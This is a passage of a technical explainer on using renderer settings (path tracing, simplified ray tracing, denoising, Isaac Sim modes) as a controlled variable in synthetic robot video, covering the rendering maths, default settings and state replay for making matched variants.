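# Photorealistic and simplified ray-traced rendering as a controlled variable in synthetic robot video

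## What the comparison is for

Synthetic robot video is footage of a robot in a physics simulator. Researchers use it to train and test models meant for real robots, because simulated episodes are cheap to produce and come with an exact record of where every object was. A program called a renderer computes the image that a camera in the simulated scene would record. An experimenter can render the same episode several times with different settings. This makes rendering fidelity, which is how closely a renderer reproduces the light transport and camera image of a real scene, an experimental variable.

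In a kitchen episode from BEHAVIOR, a simulator of household activities, a robot opens a fridge, lifts a frying pan off the countertop, sets the pan, with diced cabbage inside, on a burner, and picks up a carving knife. One version of the footage uses path tracing, which estimates each pixel by averaging many random light paths through the scene. The other uses simplified ray tracing, with reflections, ambient occlusion (the darkening of creases and contact points) and several other effects switched off. A model receives the frames and a shuffled list of the robot's actions, and has to put the list in order. *ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this kind.

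Suppose the model places 70 steps in 100 correctly on the path-traced version and 60 on the stripped one. The pan, the knife, the camera position and the right answer are the same in both, so the ten-point difference must come from appearance, or from chance if the test is small. Appearance can lower a score in two ways. The stripped frames may look unlike the pictures the model learned from, or they may contain less information. Without the dark line where the pan meets the burner, for example, anyone would find it harder to tell whether the pan is down or hovering just above. Showing both versions to people would help to separate these explanations. If people's scores also drop by ten points, the stripped frames probably lack information needed for the task.

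### States first, pictures afterwards

The comparison is possible because a simulator computes what happens separately from how it looks. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, writes the two parts as two conditional distributions:

$$s_{t+1} \sim P_{\xi}(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_t \sim O_{\psi}(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the simulated world at step $t$, including the pose of every object and joint, $a_t$ is the robot's action, and $o_t$ is the observation, in this case a camera image. The settings $\xi$ are physical and numerical, such as masses, friction and the length of a time step. The settings $\psi$ control the observation and include the camera model, the lighting and the renderer's quality settings. Since $\psi$ does not appear in the left-hand expression, changing it cannot move the pan. An experimenter can save the states $s_0, \dots,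 s_T$ once and render them under both $\psi_A$ and $\psi_B$. This produces matched variants, which are renderings of identical simulator states that differ only in renderer settings.

Some toolkits routinely record a robot's motion first and render it later. The *Renderers* page for robosuite, a set of simulated manipulation tasks that run on the MuJoCo physics engine, describes this process. A user records a demonstration in MuJoCo, and a script later loads the saved file into NVIDIA's Isaac Sim and renders it by ray tracing or path tracing, depending on a single argument. *PhyVisGen* (2026), a pipeline that produces training data for robot manipulation, also sends finished trajectories to a separate path-tracing renderer.

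The separation is strict only while the actions come from a recording. If a policy (the program that controls the robot) chooses each action from the latest rendered frame, then $o_t$ affects $a_t$, and $a_t$ affects $s_{t+1}$. Given two renderings of the same opening frame, the policy may move the gripper to points a few millimetres apart, and a few seconds later the two runs may contain different events. Only the starting states match, so the experimenter has to compare success rates over many runs instead of comparing pairs of frames.

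### The visual gap

The visual gap is the difference in appearance between simulated and real footage, apart from differences in physics. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, draws a similar line between a mismatch in what the robot observes and a mismatch in how it interacts with things. A more exact definition comes from Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*:

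$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{S}_r}\big[\, D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big) \big]$$

The "perception gap" is the average dissimilarity $D$ between simulated and real sensor readings of the same state, taken over the states that occur in the real world. It covers every sensor on the robot, including depth cameras and joint encoders. The visual gap is the part that concerns ordinary camera images.

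Better ray tracing can close only part of the visual gap between synthetic and real video. Tracing more light paths per pixel simulates light more accurately in the scene as modelled, but it does not correct a generic wood texture or a coarse mesh. It also does not add lens flare, chromatic aberration or rolling-shutter skew, all of which Aljalbout and colleagues list among the camera effects that simple renderers leave out.

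The gap matters for sim-to-real transfer, in which a model trained in simulation is used in the real world. One way to improve transfer is to make the simulated images more realistic. Domain randomisation instead trains the model on widely varied simulated scenes so that reality falls within their range. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) state this aim formally in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*. The randomised simulator should be able to produce every image the real world can, though not necessarily as often. They vary wall and table textures, irrelevant objects on the table, camera position, lighting and table height.

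The two approaches interact. A model trained on hundreds of textures and lamp colours may have learned to ignore much of what path tracing improves. So a finding about the value of rendering quality holds for the amount of randomisation used in that experiment, and may not hold for more or less.

### World models, vision-language models and vision-language-action models

A world model predicts how a scene changes when an agent acts. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that predict the next state, usually as a compact code, from video world models, which generate future frames. A physics simulator also predicts the effects of an action, but *A Survey* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the simulator, an explicit environment outside the robot, from the world model, an internal representation that the robot can plan with. A video world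 model trained on synthetic footage depends on the renderer for both its input and the frames it learns to reproduce.

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so it never has to generate a picture. Wang and colleagues call their ordering test "world modeling" because the right order depends on what each action does to the scene, but the model answers with only a list of numbers.

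A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that maps camera images and an instruction to motor commands. Mei and colleagues note that many current ones have a vision-language model at their core. Jin and colleagues write the policy as $\pi(a_{t:t+M} \mid o_t, l)$, which takes the current image $o_t$ and the instruction $l$ and produces a short run of actions, in their case target joint angles. Producing these actions takes more precision than ordering events. Describing the kitchen episode requires recognizing that the pan is on the burner, while picking up the pan requires locating its handle to within the gripper's error tolerance.

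### Three separate questions

People who ask whether rendering quality matters may have any of three experiments in mind.

| Question | What the experimenter changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Does a trained model's score change when its test images are re-rendered? | Renderer settings of the test images | The model |
| Does a model learn something different from cheaper renderings? | Renderer settings of the training images | The training recipe and the test images |
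| Does a policy trained on better renderings work better on a real robot? | Renderer settings of the training images | The training recipe, the robot and the physical tasks |

Published results on rendering quality already differ. Wang and colleagues found no significant change in score when they re-rendered test frames for two vision-language models. Jin and colleagues report that policies trained in higher-fidelity simulation did better on real robots, though the gains shrank as fidelity rose. These results are compatible when read against the table, because the first concerns test images for a finished model and the second concerns training images for a policy.

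Re-rendering the test images could have no effect on a finished model even if the choice of renderer matters during training. A large vision-language model has trained on an enormous range of pictures, which is probably why it tolerates odd lighting. Re-rendering the test images checks whether it also tolerates these particular changes. It doesn't show how a model trained only on images from one simplified renderer would behave. If that renderer had reflections switched off, the model would never have seen a gripper mirrored in a steel fridge door, and might treat the reflection as a second gripper.

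Errors can also compound in robot control in a way they don't in a quiz. *Physical AI* restates a result that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. It concerns a policy that imitates an expert, makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the expert visits, and can lose at most one point per step. Over $T$ steps, the policy's extra loss can grow in proportion to $T^2\epsilon$, because an early mistake leads to situations that no demonstration covered. With a constant of one and 200 steps, an error rate of 0.1 per cent gives a worst-case extra loss of 40 points out of a possible 200, and an error rate of 0.2 per cent gives 80. Real policies often recover from small mistakes, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent could still matter on a robot, and a test with a few hundred questions cannot detect it.

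A model trained on path-traced frames may well beat an otherwise identical model trained on simplified frames when both are tested on path-traced frames, just because its training and test images match. That result would not show that it has learned anything more general. Testing for that requires footage that favours neither model, and real footage is the obvious choice. Even success on real footage does not show that the robot can do the task. A policy can locate a pan correctly and still drop it because the simulator had the friction wrong.

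### Cost, and trust in simulated results

Path tracing is slow. For a simple task in which an arm lifts a cube, robosuite gives approximate speeds on one NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card of 3,500 frames per second for MuJoCo's default renderer, 58 for ray tracing and 2.8 for path tracing with 64 samples per pixel. At these speeds, a one-minute clip from one camera at 30 frames per second takes about half a second to render with the default renderer, about half a minute with ray tracing and nearly eleven minutes with path tracing. Rendering 10,000 such clips on the same card would take roughly an hour and a half, three and a half days and 74 days, respectively.

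The ray tracing in those figures is not the simplified kind, and a full kitchen would probably take longer to render than a cube on a table, but the order of magnitude matters more than the exact numbers. *Physical AI* notes that once physics runs quickly on graphics cards, rendering becomes the bottleneck for policies that use images. A developer with a fixed budget must therefore choose between fewer, better-looking episodes and many more plain ones. robosuite recommends path tracing to users who have the time, because the results are photorealistic. Only an experiment can show whether a trained model gains enough from path tracing to justify taking twenty times as long as ray tracing.

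The comparison also matters because laboratories increasingly want to use simulators to judge policies as well as to train them. Yang, Eppner and colleagues argue in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) that a benchmark needs photorealistic images if its scores are to predict performance on real robots. They cite earlier work in which performance fell by as much as 24 to 30 per cent between simulation and reality. That figure combines the effects of contact physics, visual appearance and the dynamics of the environment, so it cannot show how much of the drop comes from rendering. Comparing matched variants can at least measure the part that depends on the renderer's settings.

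How much rendering error a benchmark can tolerate depends on its use. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which Kadian and colleagues introduced. It is the Pearson correlation between several policies' scores in simulation and their scores on the real robot. If three policies succeed in 80, 60 and 40 per cent of real trials, and crude rendering lowers each score by 20 points, their simulated scores are 60, 40 and 20. Every score is wrong, but the correlation is a perfect 1 and the best policy still ranks first. If crude rendering instead lowers the best policy's score by 50 points and doesn't affect the others, the simulated scores are 30, 60 and 40. The correlation falls to about −0.3 and the best policy ranks last.

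A laboratory that only wants to rank policies can use less realistic frames, provided they lower all the policies' scores about equally. It can check this without a physical robot by scoring the same policies under simplified and photorealistic rendering. If the order changes by more than chance would explain, at least one of the two renderings is misleading. If the order holds, the simplified renderer is as useful for ranking as the photorealistic one, though both rankings could still be wrong in the same way, which only trials on a physical robot can show.

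## What path tracing, simplified ray tracing and denoising do to a frame

A renderer has to work out how much light each visible surface sends towards the camera. The rendering equation, which the computer scientist James Kajiya published in 1986, gives that amount for a point $x$ and a viewing direction $\omega_o$:

$$L_o(x,\omega_o) = L_e(x,\omega_o) + \int_{\Omega} f_r(x,\omega_i,\omega_o)\,L_i(x,\omega_i)\,(n\cdot\omega_i)\,d\omega_i$$

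The left-hand side is the light that leaves the surface. $L_e$ is the light the surface emits, which is zero for a frying pan and large for a lamp. The integral adds up the light arriving from every direction $\omega_i$ in $\Omega$, the hemisphere above the surface. $L_i$ is the light arriving from one direction, and $f_r$ describes how strongly the material reflects light from that direction towards the viewer. $f_r$ is the same in all directions for matt paint, but for polished steel it is close to zero except around the mirror direction. The last factor, $n\cdot\omega_i$, is the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and the surface normal $n$. It accounts for slanting light spreading over a larger area.

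The equation is hard to solve because $L_i$ at one point is $L_o$ at another. For example, the light a cupboard door reflects onto a countertop depends on the light that reached the door from the ceiling, some of which came from the countertop.

### Random paths and noise

Path tracing follows the light backwards. The renderer sends a ray from a pixel into the scene, finds the surface it hits, picks a random new direction, and continues until the path reaches a lamp, leaves the scene or uses up its allowed bounces. It then averages $N$ such paths, where $N$ is the number of samples per pixel:

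$$\hat{L}_o = L_e + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{f_r(x,\omega_j,\omega_o)\,L_i(x,\omega_j)\,(n\cdot\omega_j)}{p(\omega_j)}$$

Here $p(\omega_j)$ is the probability density with which the renderer samples direction $\omega_j$. Dividing by it keeps the average correct when the renderer samples some directions more often than others, as it does on steel, where only directions near the mirror direction contribute much.

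With few samples, the average is a rough guess. Suppose a quarter of the random paths from one point on a countertop reach a bright ceiling panel, which counts as 1, and the rest end in darkness, which counts as 0. The correct average is 0.25. The standard deviation of a single sample is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$, and averaging $N$ samples divides this by $\sqrt{N}$. With 4 samples the typical error is 0.22, almost as large as the correct average. With 32 it is 0.077, and with 512 it is 0.019. Neighbouring pixels have different errors, so an evenly coloured countertop looks grainy.

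Noise falls with the square root of the sample count, so increasing from 4 to 32 samples per pixel reduces noise by a factor of $\sqrt{32/4} \approx 2.8$ and takes eight times the computation. NVIDIA's *RTX* page lists a default limit of 512 samples per pixel for its path-tracing mode. If each sample takes the same time, going from 64 samples to 512 would slow robosuite's path tracing from 2.8 frames per second to about one frame every three seconds.

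Practical renderers reduce the noise by aiming some rays directly at the lamps instead of relying on paths to hit them by chance. The remaining noise is concentrated where light arrives only indirectly, such as inside an open cupboard. It can also be concentrated around glowing objects that the renderer doesn't sample as light sources. NVIDIA's path tracer leaves "mesh-light sampling" off by default, so a glowing strip modelled as an ordinary object with a luminous material lights the scene only when paths hit it by chance.

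A path occasionally reaches a very bright light source by an unlikely route and leaves a single overly bright pixel, called a firefly. NVIDIA's path tracer prevents this by clamping the brightness of each ray, at 3,200 by default. NVIDIA warns that clamping can lose energy, which makes the image slightly too dark. More samples reduce noise but do not restore the lost light.

### Path depth

Limiting the number of bounces also removes light. Imagine a closed room in which every surface gives off the same light $L_e$ and reflects a fraction $\rho$ of what reaches it. The integral reduces to $\rho L$, so $L = L_e + \rho L$, and substituting the equation into itself gives a series:

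$$L = L_e\,(1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \rho^3 + \dots) = \frac{L_e}{1-\rho}$$

Each term is light that has bounced once more than the light in the term before. Stopping after $k$ terms captures a fraction $1-\rho^k$ of the full brightness. If the surfaces reflect 70 per cent of the light, four terms give 76 per cent and eight give 94 per cent. In a freshly painted white room that reflects 85 per cent, four terms give 48 per cent and eight give 73 per cent. In a dark room that reflects 30 per cent, four terms give 99 per cent. Limiting path depth therefore removes a larger share of the light from a white kitchen than from a warehouse with black shelving.

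Short paths also change colours. If the surfaces reflect 70 per cent of red light and 40 per cent of blue, the room should have twice as much red light as blue when all the terms are summed. With only four terms, the ratio is about 1.6, so the wood looks greyer than it should.

A real room loses light through windows and doorways, so the closed room overstates the average error. But the error is uneven across a real room. A lamp lights the top of the counter directly, so cutting light paths short barely affects it. The back of a shelf, which receives only light that has bounced several times, may turn almost black. A camera's automatic exposure adjusts the whole image, so correcting the shelf would make the counter too bright.

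NVIDIA's path tracer allows four bounces by default, and six for mirror-like reflection and for transmission through materials such as glass. NVIDIA's *Real-Time Path-Tracing* lists three for both in the faster mode. *Source code for isaaclab.sim.simulation_cfg* gives a default of two bounces for Isaac Lab, a robot-learning framework built on NVIDIA's simulator Isaac Sim. It adds that indirect diffuse light, which matt surfaces pass to one another, needs at least three. With the default limit, the path tracer therefore leaves out the soft indirect light that people usually expect from path tracing. These counts need not match $k$ in the formula, since renderers differ in what they count as the first bounce.

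Glass uses up bounces quickly. A ray that crosses an empty tumbler modelled with wall thickness passes through four glass surfaces before it reaches the background. With a limit of three bounces, the path may end inside the tumbler and leave a dark patch where the background should be visible.

### Separate passes and ambient occlusion

For years real-time renderers could not afford enough random paths, and they divided the problem into pieces. NVIDIA's *RTX* page for the real-time mode of Isaac Sim 4.0 describes the method. One pass computes direct light with shadows, and others compute ambient occlusion, indirect diffuse light, reflections, and light passing through translucent materials. The renderer denoises each pass separately and then combines the results. In simplified form, with $D$ for a denoiser:

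$$C \approx D_1(L_{\text{direct}}) + D_2(L_{\text{indirect}}) + D_3(L_{\text{reflected}}) + \rho\,L_a\,D_4(A)$$

The final term approximates, with little computation, all the light the other passes leave out. $L_a$ is a constant ambient brightness and $A$ is the ambient occlusion. According to an older version of NVIDIA's *RTX* page on the path-tracing mode, that mode handles every kind of light in one pass per frame, instead of summing separate passes, and then denoises the result once.

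Ambient occlusion measures how open a point is to its surroundings:

$$A(x) = \frac{1}{\pi}\int_{\Omega} V_r(x,\omega)\,(n\cdot\omega)\,d\omega$$

$V_r$ is 1 if a ray from $x$ travels a distance $r$ in direction $\omega$ without hitting anything, and 0 otherwise. The formula follows from the rendering equation if the surface is matt, so that $f_r = \rho/\pi$, and the incoming light $L_i$ equals $L_a$ in open directions and zero in blocked ones.

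Suppose a round gripper pad of radius 2 cm faces down at a height $h$ above a table. For the point on the table directly below the pad's centre, the integral gives $A = h^2/(h^2 + 2^2)$, with $h$ in centimetres. The point keeps 80 per cent of its ambient light when the pad is at 4 cm, 50 per cent at 2 cm, 20 per cent at 1 cm and 6 per cent at half a centimetre. The table below the pad therefore darkens sharply over the last centimetres of the descent, when a viewer needs to judge whether the gripper has reached it. Without ambient occlusion or computed indirect light, the ambient term is equally bright at all these heights.

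Both assumptions are wrong in a real kitchen. The table reflects light onto the underside of the pad, which reflects some back, so the underside is not black and the true shading is lighter than $A$ and takes on the pad's colour. The open directions also bring different light when one of them contains a window, but ambient occlusion darkens a crease equally whether it faces the window or the opposite wall.

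Darkening also depends on the distance $r$, beyond which geometry has no effect, according to NVIDIA's *RTX Real-Time Settings*. The default is 35, with no unit given. In a scene measured in centimetres, that reaches from a pan to the neighbouring objects, but in metres it would reach the walls in every direction, and a closed kitchen would lose its ambient light everywhere.

### Four modes, and two meanings of "ray-traced"

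Isaac Sim renders images with NVIDIA's Omniverse RTX Renderer. NVIDIA's *Rendering modes* lists the renderer's modes and the names used to select them in a script.

| Mode | Name in a script | How it computes light |
|---|---|---|
| Real-Time 2.0 (default) | `RealTimePathTracing` | Path tracing with few samples, completed by neural networks |
| Interactive (Path Tracing) | `PathTracing` | Path tracing that accumulates many samples |
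| Real-Time (Legacy) | `RaytracedLighting` | Separate passes, each denoised |
| Minimal | `MinimalRendering` | Direct light from one lamp, hard shadows, no indirect light |

The default mode is thus a path tracer, while the mode with "Raytraced" in its script name uses separate passes. NVIDIA's *Omniverse RTX Renderer* describes both Real-Time 2.0 and Interactive as solving the rendering equation by path tracing. Their results differ most in depth of field, volumes such as smoke, and subsurface scattering, where light enters a material such as wax and exits at a different point.

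Real-Time 2.0 recently became the default in version 108.0 of Kit, the software on which Isaac Sim runs, according to NVIDIA's *108.0 Release Highlights*. Isaac Sim 5.1 still used Kit 107.3.3, and Isaac Sim 6.0 moved to Kit 110.1.1, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for each version. The latest version in NVIDIA's *Release notes* is Isaac Sim 6.2.0, on Kit 110.4.0. A paper that reports "real-time ray tracing" in Isaac Sim 5.1 therefore probably used separate passes, and one that reports the default real-time mode of 6.0 or later used path tracing. A script that requests the new mode may still get the old one, as a user of Isaac Sim 5.0.0 reports in the forum thread *Enable new RTX Realtime 2.0 in SimulationApp*.

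An experimenter who wants simplified ray tracing can switch off each effect separately in the legacy mode, but NVIDIA says in *RTX Real-Time (Legacy) mode* that it will eventually remove that mode. The settings NVIDIA lists for real-time path tracing include bounce limits but no switches for shadows, reflections or ambient occlusion. A path tracer has no separate ambient occlusion to turn off, because creases darken as a result of fewer paths escaping from them. Lowering the bounce limits comes closest to the old switches, but one limit affects several kinds of light at once.

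Minimal mode is a far more drastic simplification. It uses only the first distant light in the scene, a lamp with parallel rays like the sun, so a kitchen lit only by ceiling panels would be left with just ambient light. NVIDIA's *Render Modes*, which documents the same renderer in the ovrtx library, describes Minimal as based on rasterization, the older technique of projecting triangles onto the screen, so it would be wrong to call it "ray-traced". A script copied between Isaac Sim and ovrtx may also select the wrong shading mode. In Isaac Sim, mode 1 evaluates materials in full and mode 3 paints every surface one constant colour, but NVIDIA's *Minimal* gives the opposite numbering for ovrtx.

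### What each switch removes

The next table compares the defaults NVIDIA gives for the legacy mode with those in Isaac Lab's source code. Isaac Lab's settings are initially unset, and preset files normally fill them in, so the last column lists stated defaults, which a given run may not use.

| Effect | Setting | Legacy mode | Isaac Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct light | `/rtx/directLighting/enabled` | On | Off |
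| Shadows | `/rtx/shadows/enabled` | On | On |
| Indirect diffuse light | `/rtx/indirectDiffuse/enabled` | On | Off |
| Ambient occlusion | `/rtx/ambientOcclusion/enabled` | On | Off |
| Ambient brightness | `/rtx/sceneDb/ambientLightIntensity` | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Reflections | `/rtx/reflections/enabled` | On | Off |
| Translucency | `/rtx/translucency/enabled` | On | Off |
| Direct-light samples per pixel | `/rtx/directLighting/sampledLighting/samplesPerPixel` | 2 | 1 |

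Without **reflections**, a steel fridge door no longer reflects the kitchen and becomes a flat, dark panel, perhaps with a bright spot from a lamp, because metals have almost no colour apart from what they reflect. The robot also loses a clue to height. On a glossy counter, a pan held 1 cm up appears 2 cm away from its mirror image, and the two meet when the pan touches down. Even with reflections on, the legacy mode follows them for only one bounce by default, so a kettle seen in the fridge door has no reflections on it. NVIDIA's *In-Depth Render Settings* recommends at least two bounces. To save time, the renderer approximates reflections on surfaces rougher than a set threshold, which would include many brushed metals.

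Turning off **ambient occlusion** can weaken or remove the soft dark line where objects meet, such as under the gripper pad, around the base of a pan, or in the gap between a drawer and its frame. The loss is smaller when the renderer computes indirect light, because that pass also darkens these places, based on a calculation of the light that reaches them. With indirect light off and ambient brightness at zero, ambient occlusion may have nothing to darken, so turning it off may have no effect.

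**Shadows** form where an object blocks the light from a particular lamp. With them off, light passes through the robot's arm and closed cupboard doors. With shadows on, if a lamp shines at 45 degrees, the shadow of a gripper 5 cm above the table falls 5 cm to one side and moves towards the gripper as it descends. Turning shadows off removes this cue to the gripper's height.

The blur at a shadow's edge also shows how high an object is above the table. Under a ceiling panel 30 cm wide and 2 m above the table, a finger 10 cm up casts a shadow with a blurred border about 1.6 cm wide. At 1 cm up, the border is 1.5 mm wide. Minimal mode draws only hard shadows, so it keeps the shadow's position but loses this change in sharpness.

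**Sampled lighting** picks a few lamps at random for each pixel and scales up the result, instead of working through every lamp. Changing this setting affects grain and stability, but should not make any object or shadow disappear from a still frame. NVIDIA recommended the sampled method for scenes with ten or more lamps and as the closer match to path tracing, with some loss of stability from frame to frame. In that version, an automatic option turned sampling on whenever a scene had more than ten lamps, so adding an eleventh lamp could turn it back on after an experimenter had switched it off.

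**Ambient light** adds the same brightness everywhere, including places no lamp reaches. If a lamp contributes 1.0 to a tabletop and there is no ambient light, a fully shadowed area is black. Ambient light of 0.5 raises the lit area to 1.5 and the shadow to 0.5, a contrast of three to one. More ambient light makes objects under shelves easier to see but shadows harder to notice. A simplified renderer often has to use ambient light in place of indirect light. Without either, the inside of a fridge is black unless a lamp shines into it.

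**Indirect diffuse light** also carries colour, so with that pass on, a red bowl tints the white counter beside it. **Translucency** controls whether the camera sees properly through glass, which matters if the robot has to tell a full jar from an empty one. A related setting, fractional cutout opacity, affects fine fabrics and layered materials. It is off by default in the legacy mode and on in the path tracer, so switching between those modes may change the look of a curtain as well as the lighting.

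Wang and colleagues turned off several of these effects at once. A drop in score in such an experiment would not show whether the missing reflections or the missing contact shadows caused it. Separating the effects requires a set of frames for each one, with only that effect turned off. Because the effects overlap, the separate drops may not add up to the drop from turning them all off together.

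### Denoisers and upscaling

A denoiser estimates what the image would look like with far more samples. NVIDIA's OptiX denoiser uses a neural network that takes the grainy image and clean images of the surface colours and surface normals. These guide images help the network distinguish real edges, such as the edge of a knife, from noise, such as a speckle on a plain wall. Intel's Open Image Denoise (OIDN), an open-source alternative, accepts the same kinds of guide. NVIDIA says OptiX cuts rendering time by an order of magnitude at a given image quality. By the square-root rule, rendering with a tenth of the samples leaves about 3.2 times as much noise for the network to remove.

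Turning the denoiser off leaves every object in place but covers the frame in grain, most heavily in dim areas. The grain makes small, low-contrast details, such as a crack between two tiles, hard to see. Turning the denoiser on can also hide detail, because its network sometimes removes fine detail along with the noise. In the forum thread *DLSS-RR suppressing high-frequency normal maps in RT 2.0*, a user describes a denoiser blurring away a surface's fine orange-peel texture. The texture came back when the user disabled the denoiser or after the camera had been still for several seconds, so it might never appear in denoised video from a moving robot camera.

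DLSS-RR (Ray Reconstruction) is the denoiser in DLSS (Deep Learning Super Sampling), NVIDIA's set of neural networks for real-time images. With Super Resolution, another of these networks, the renderer produces a smaller image and the network enlarges it. The Performance setting usually renders half the width and height, so a 224 by 224 image starts as 112 by 112. A two-pixel gap between a finger and a cube is then rendered one pixel wide, and whether it appears in the final image depends on the network. Isaac Lab's *Configuring RTX Rendering Settings* advises at least 100 by 100 pixels per camera. Below that, it suggests DLAA, a variant that starts from the full resolution.

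Frame Generation, a third network, inserts generated frames between rendered ones. The legacy mode turns it on by default if the graphics card supports it, and Isaac Lab turns it off. A dataset should not contain inserted frames because they don't correspond to any simulator state, so their images would not match the logged robot poses.

The settings panel is not always a reliable guide to whether denoising took place. NVIDIA describes a blend factor $b$ that mixes the two images:

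$$C = (1-b)\,C_{\text{denoised}} + b\,C_{\text{noisy}}$$

The same page lists the denoiser as on by default but the default $b$ as 1.0, which it describes as showing the image with no denoising. NVIDIA's *Path Tracing*, for ovrtx, lists the default as 0.0, which shows only the denoised image. One of the entries may be a mistake. Adaptive sampling, which stops adding samples to a pixel once its noise is low enough, is also off by default in Omniverse but on by default in ovrtx. Two frames labelled "512 samples, denoised" could therefore have been processed quite differently, and the difference will be visible on a plain, dimly lit wall at full magnification.

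The choice of denoiser also depends on the hardware. NVIDIA's compatibility table lists Ray Reconstruction as available on its RTX graphics cards but not on the A100 or H100, two common data-centre chips. The OptiX denoiser works on all of them. A laboratory that renders its real-time frames on both workstations and an H100 cluster may get two looks in one dataset, even with identical scripts.

### Faults that appear only in motion

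Some defects are invisible in a still frame. If a denoiser treats each frame separately, it turns the grain into faint blotches, which move because the grain differs from frame to frame. A white wall seems to shimmer even though nothing in the simulator has changed. NVIDIA's OptiX has a temporal mode, off by default, that uses earlier frames to suppress this flicker. A video model trained on such footage has to use some of its capacity to predict the shimmer or learn to ignore it.

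Real-time renderers reuse earlier frames much more heavily, because they have so few samples in each. The basic method is a running average:

$$C_t = \alpha X_t + (1-\alpha)\,C'_{t-1}$$

$X_t$ is the new, noisy frame, and $C'_{t-1}$ is the previous result, shifted along motion vectors that record where each visible surface has moved. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a still scene, the noise falls to about 23 per cent of its level in a single frame, the same as averaging 19 separate frames.

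Errors appear when something changes that the motion vectors do not describe. When a gripper crosses a table, its shadow moves but the tabletop does not, so the renderer detects no motion there and keeps mixing in the old, dark colour. After ten frames, $0.9^{10}$, or 35 per cent, of the old shadow remains. At 30 frames per second, ten frames last a third of a second, in which a gripper moving at 30 cm per second travels 10 cm. A faint copy of the shadow therefore trails behind the gripper, an effect called ghosting. Reflections in a steel door can trail in the same way, and where the motion vectors are wrong, the moving part smears across the background.

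Modern denoisers reject old colours that no longer fit the new frame, and DLSS uses a trained network to do this, so actual trails are usually shorter than this calculation suggests. Trails have still caused faults in robotics software. Kit 108.0 fixed what NVIDIA called excessive ghosting on moving objects. According to Isaac Lab's *Release Notes*, version 2.0.2 corrected misaligned motion vectors in its tiled camera, which draws many simulated scenes into one large image. Rejecting old colours also leaves the denoiser with no earlier frames to use for background that a moving arm has just uncovered, so that area looks grainy or blurred for a few frames. Isaac Lab offers a setting for this, `disocclusionScale`, but advises using it only as a last resort.

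A real-time frame depends on the frames before it because of the running average. The first frames after a scene loads are worse than later ones, so ovrtx users run a warm-up loop before capturing. The path tracer does not need this because it collects all its samples for one frozen moment. Ghosting can also help a model in a way that no real camera would. When the model has to put two frames in order, a trail behind the gripper shows which way it was moving.

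### Presets and changing defaults

Few researchers set all these settings by hand. Isaac Lab offers three presets: performance, balanced and quality. If the user launches it with cameras enabled and doesn't choose a preset, it uses balanced. Without cameras enabled, that default isn't applied and the underlying software's general settings remain. The performance preset turns off reflections and translucency, among other changes. Because a preset changes many settings at once, an experiment that compares presets, like Jin and colleagues' comparison of three, measures the combined effect of those changes.

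The settings in a package can also change while its name stays the same. Isaac Lab 2.0.0, released in early 2025, switched to faster rendering settings that lowered image quality, especially under dome lights. A dome light surrounds the scene with a glowing sphere, often a panoramic photograph, and many of Isaac Lab's examples use one as their main light source. After users complained, version 2.0.2 restored the older settings. A dataset generated half before that update and half after it therefore has two kinds of lighting, even if the user's code never changed. The safest record of how a frame was rendered is a list of the setting values in effect during the run, plus the versions of Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab and the graphics card model.

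## Rendering the same robot episode in several ways

To make matched variants, an experimenter records the simulator's states, then restores each one and renders it without rerunning the physics. Other things can change by accident along with the renderer settings, and some, such as overall brightness, can change a model's score as much as the effect under study.

### Recording and replaying states

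NVIDIA's *Teleoperation Synthetic Data Generation* describes a tool for this in Isaac Sim, the Episode Recorder. It saves the position and orientation of every robot link and every selected object at each frame. On replay, it writes those poses back into the scene without calling the physics engine. Rendering no longer has to keep pace with the person steering the robot, so each frame can take as long as path tracing needs.

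NVIDIA also supports replay from a file of raw VR-controller input. This reruns the physics and the arm's controller, and the robot's path can differ from the original. This kind of replay is useful for testing controls but not for making matched variants.

ManiSkill, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, can replay either actions or states. ManiSkill's *Replaying/Converting Trajectories* warns that action replay can fail on tasks that need precision, because the simulation is not fully deterministic. The CPU and GPU versions of its physics also behave slightly differently from the same start. By default the tool leaves failed episodes out of its output, so two action replays could produce different sets of episodes. State replay avoids this, and another option selects the renderer. After copying the recording into two folders, a user can make a matched pair with two commands:

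```
python -m mani_skill.trajectory.replay_trajectory \
  --shader rt --use-env-states -o rgb --save-traj \
  --traj-path full/trajectory.h5

python -m mani_skill.trajectory.replay_trajectory \
  --shader rt-fast --use-env-states -o rgb --save-traj \
  --traj-path fast/trajectory.h5
```

RoboVerse, which runs the same tasks in several simulators, also offers both state replay and physics replay. Its *Replay Trajectories* describes state replay as "bound to succeed" across simulators and physics replay as more likely to fail. The loop in its *Tutorial 8* sets a state, refreshes the render and reads the result. Lightwheel's *dataset replay* documents a similar choice for LeIsaac, a teleoperation package for Isaac Lab. The sample command selects action replay, so a user who copies it unchanged will re-simulate the episode.

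State replay can still go wrong. If the scene lacks an object named in the recording, Isaac Sim's replay panel skips that object with a warning, and the gripper may close on empty air. NVIDIA's two faster methods of writing poses can leave a part one frame behind the part that carries it, so NVIDIA recommends the slower default. The recorder's standard channels hold only poses, which do not describe the folds in a towel or the water in a glass, so an episode with cloth or liquid needs extra channels.

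### What to hold fixed

**Scene, materials and lights.** Every version should start from the same scene file. Isaac Sim can export a flattened copy of the whole scene, which also opens on other machines. If a lamp dims during the episode, the recording should include its brightness. The recorder can store any such attribute frame by frame, but only through a Python script.

The same script can record the camera's pose, focal length, aperture and clipping range. NVIDIA's example replay program switches to a default viewpoint if it finds none of the cameras the user listed, so a misspelt name can produce a full set of images from the wrong viewpoint.

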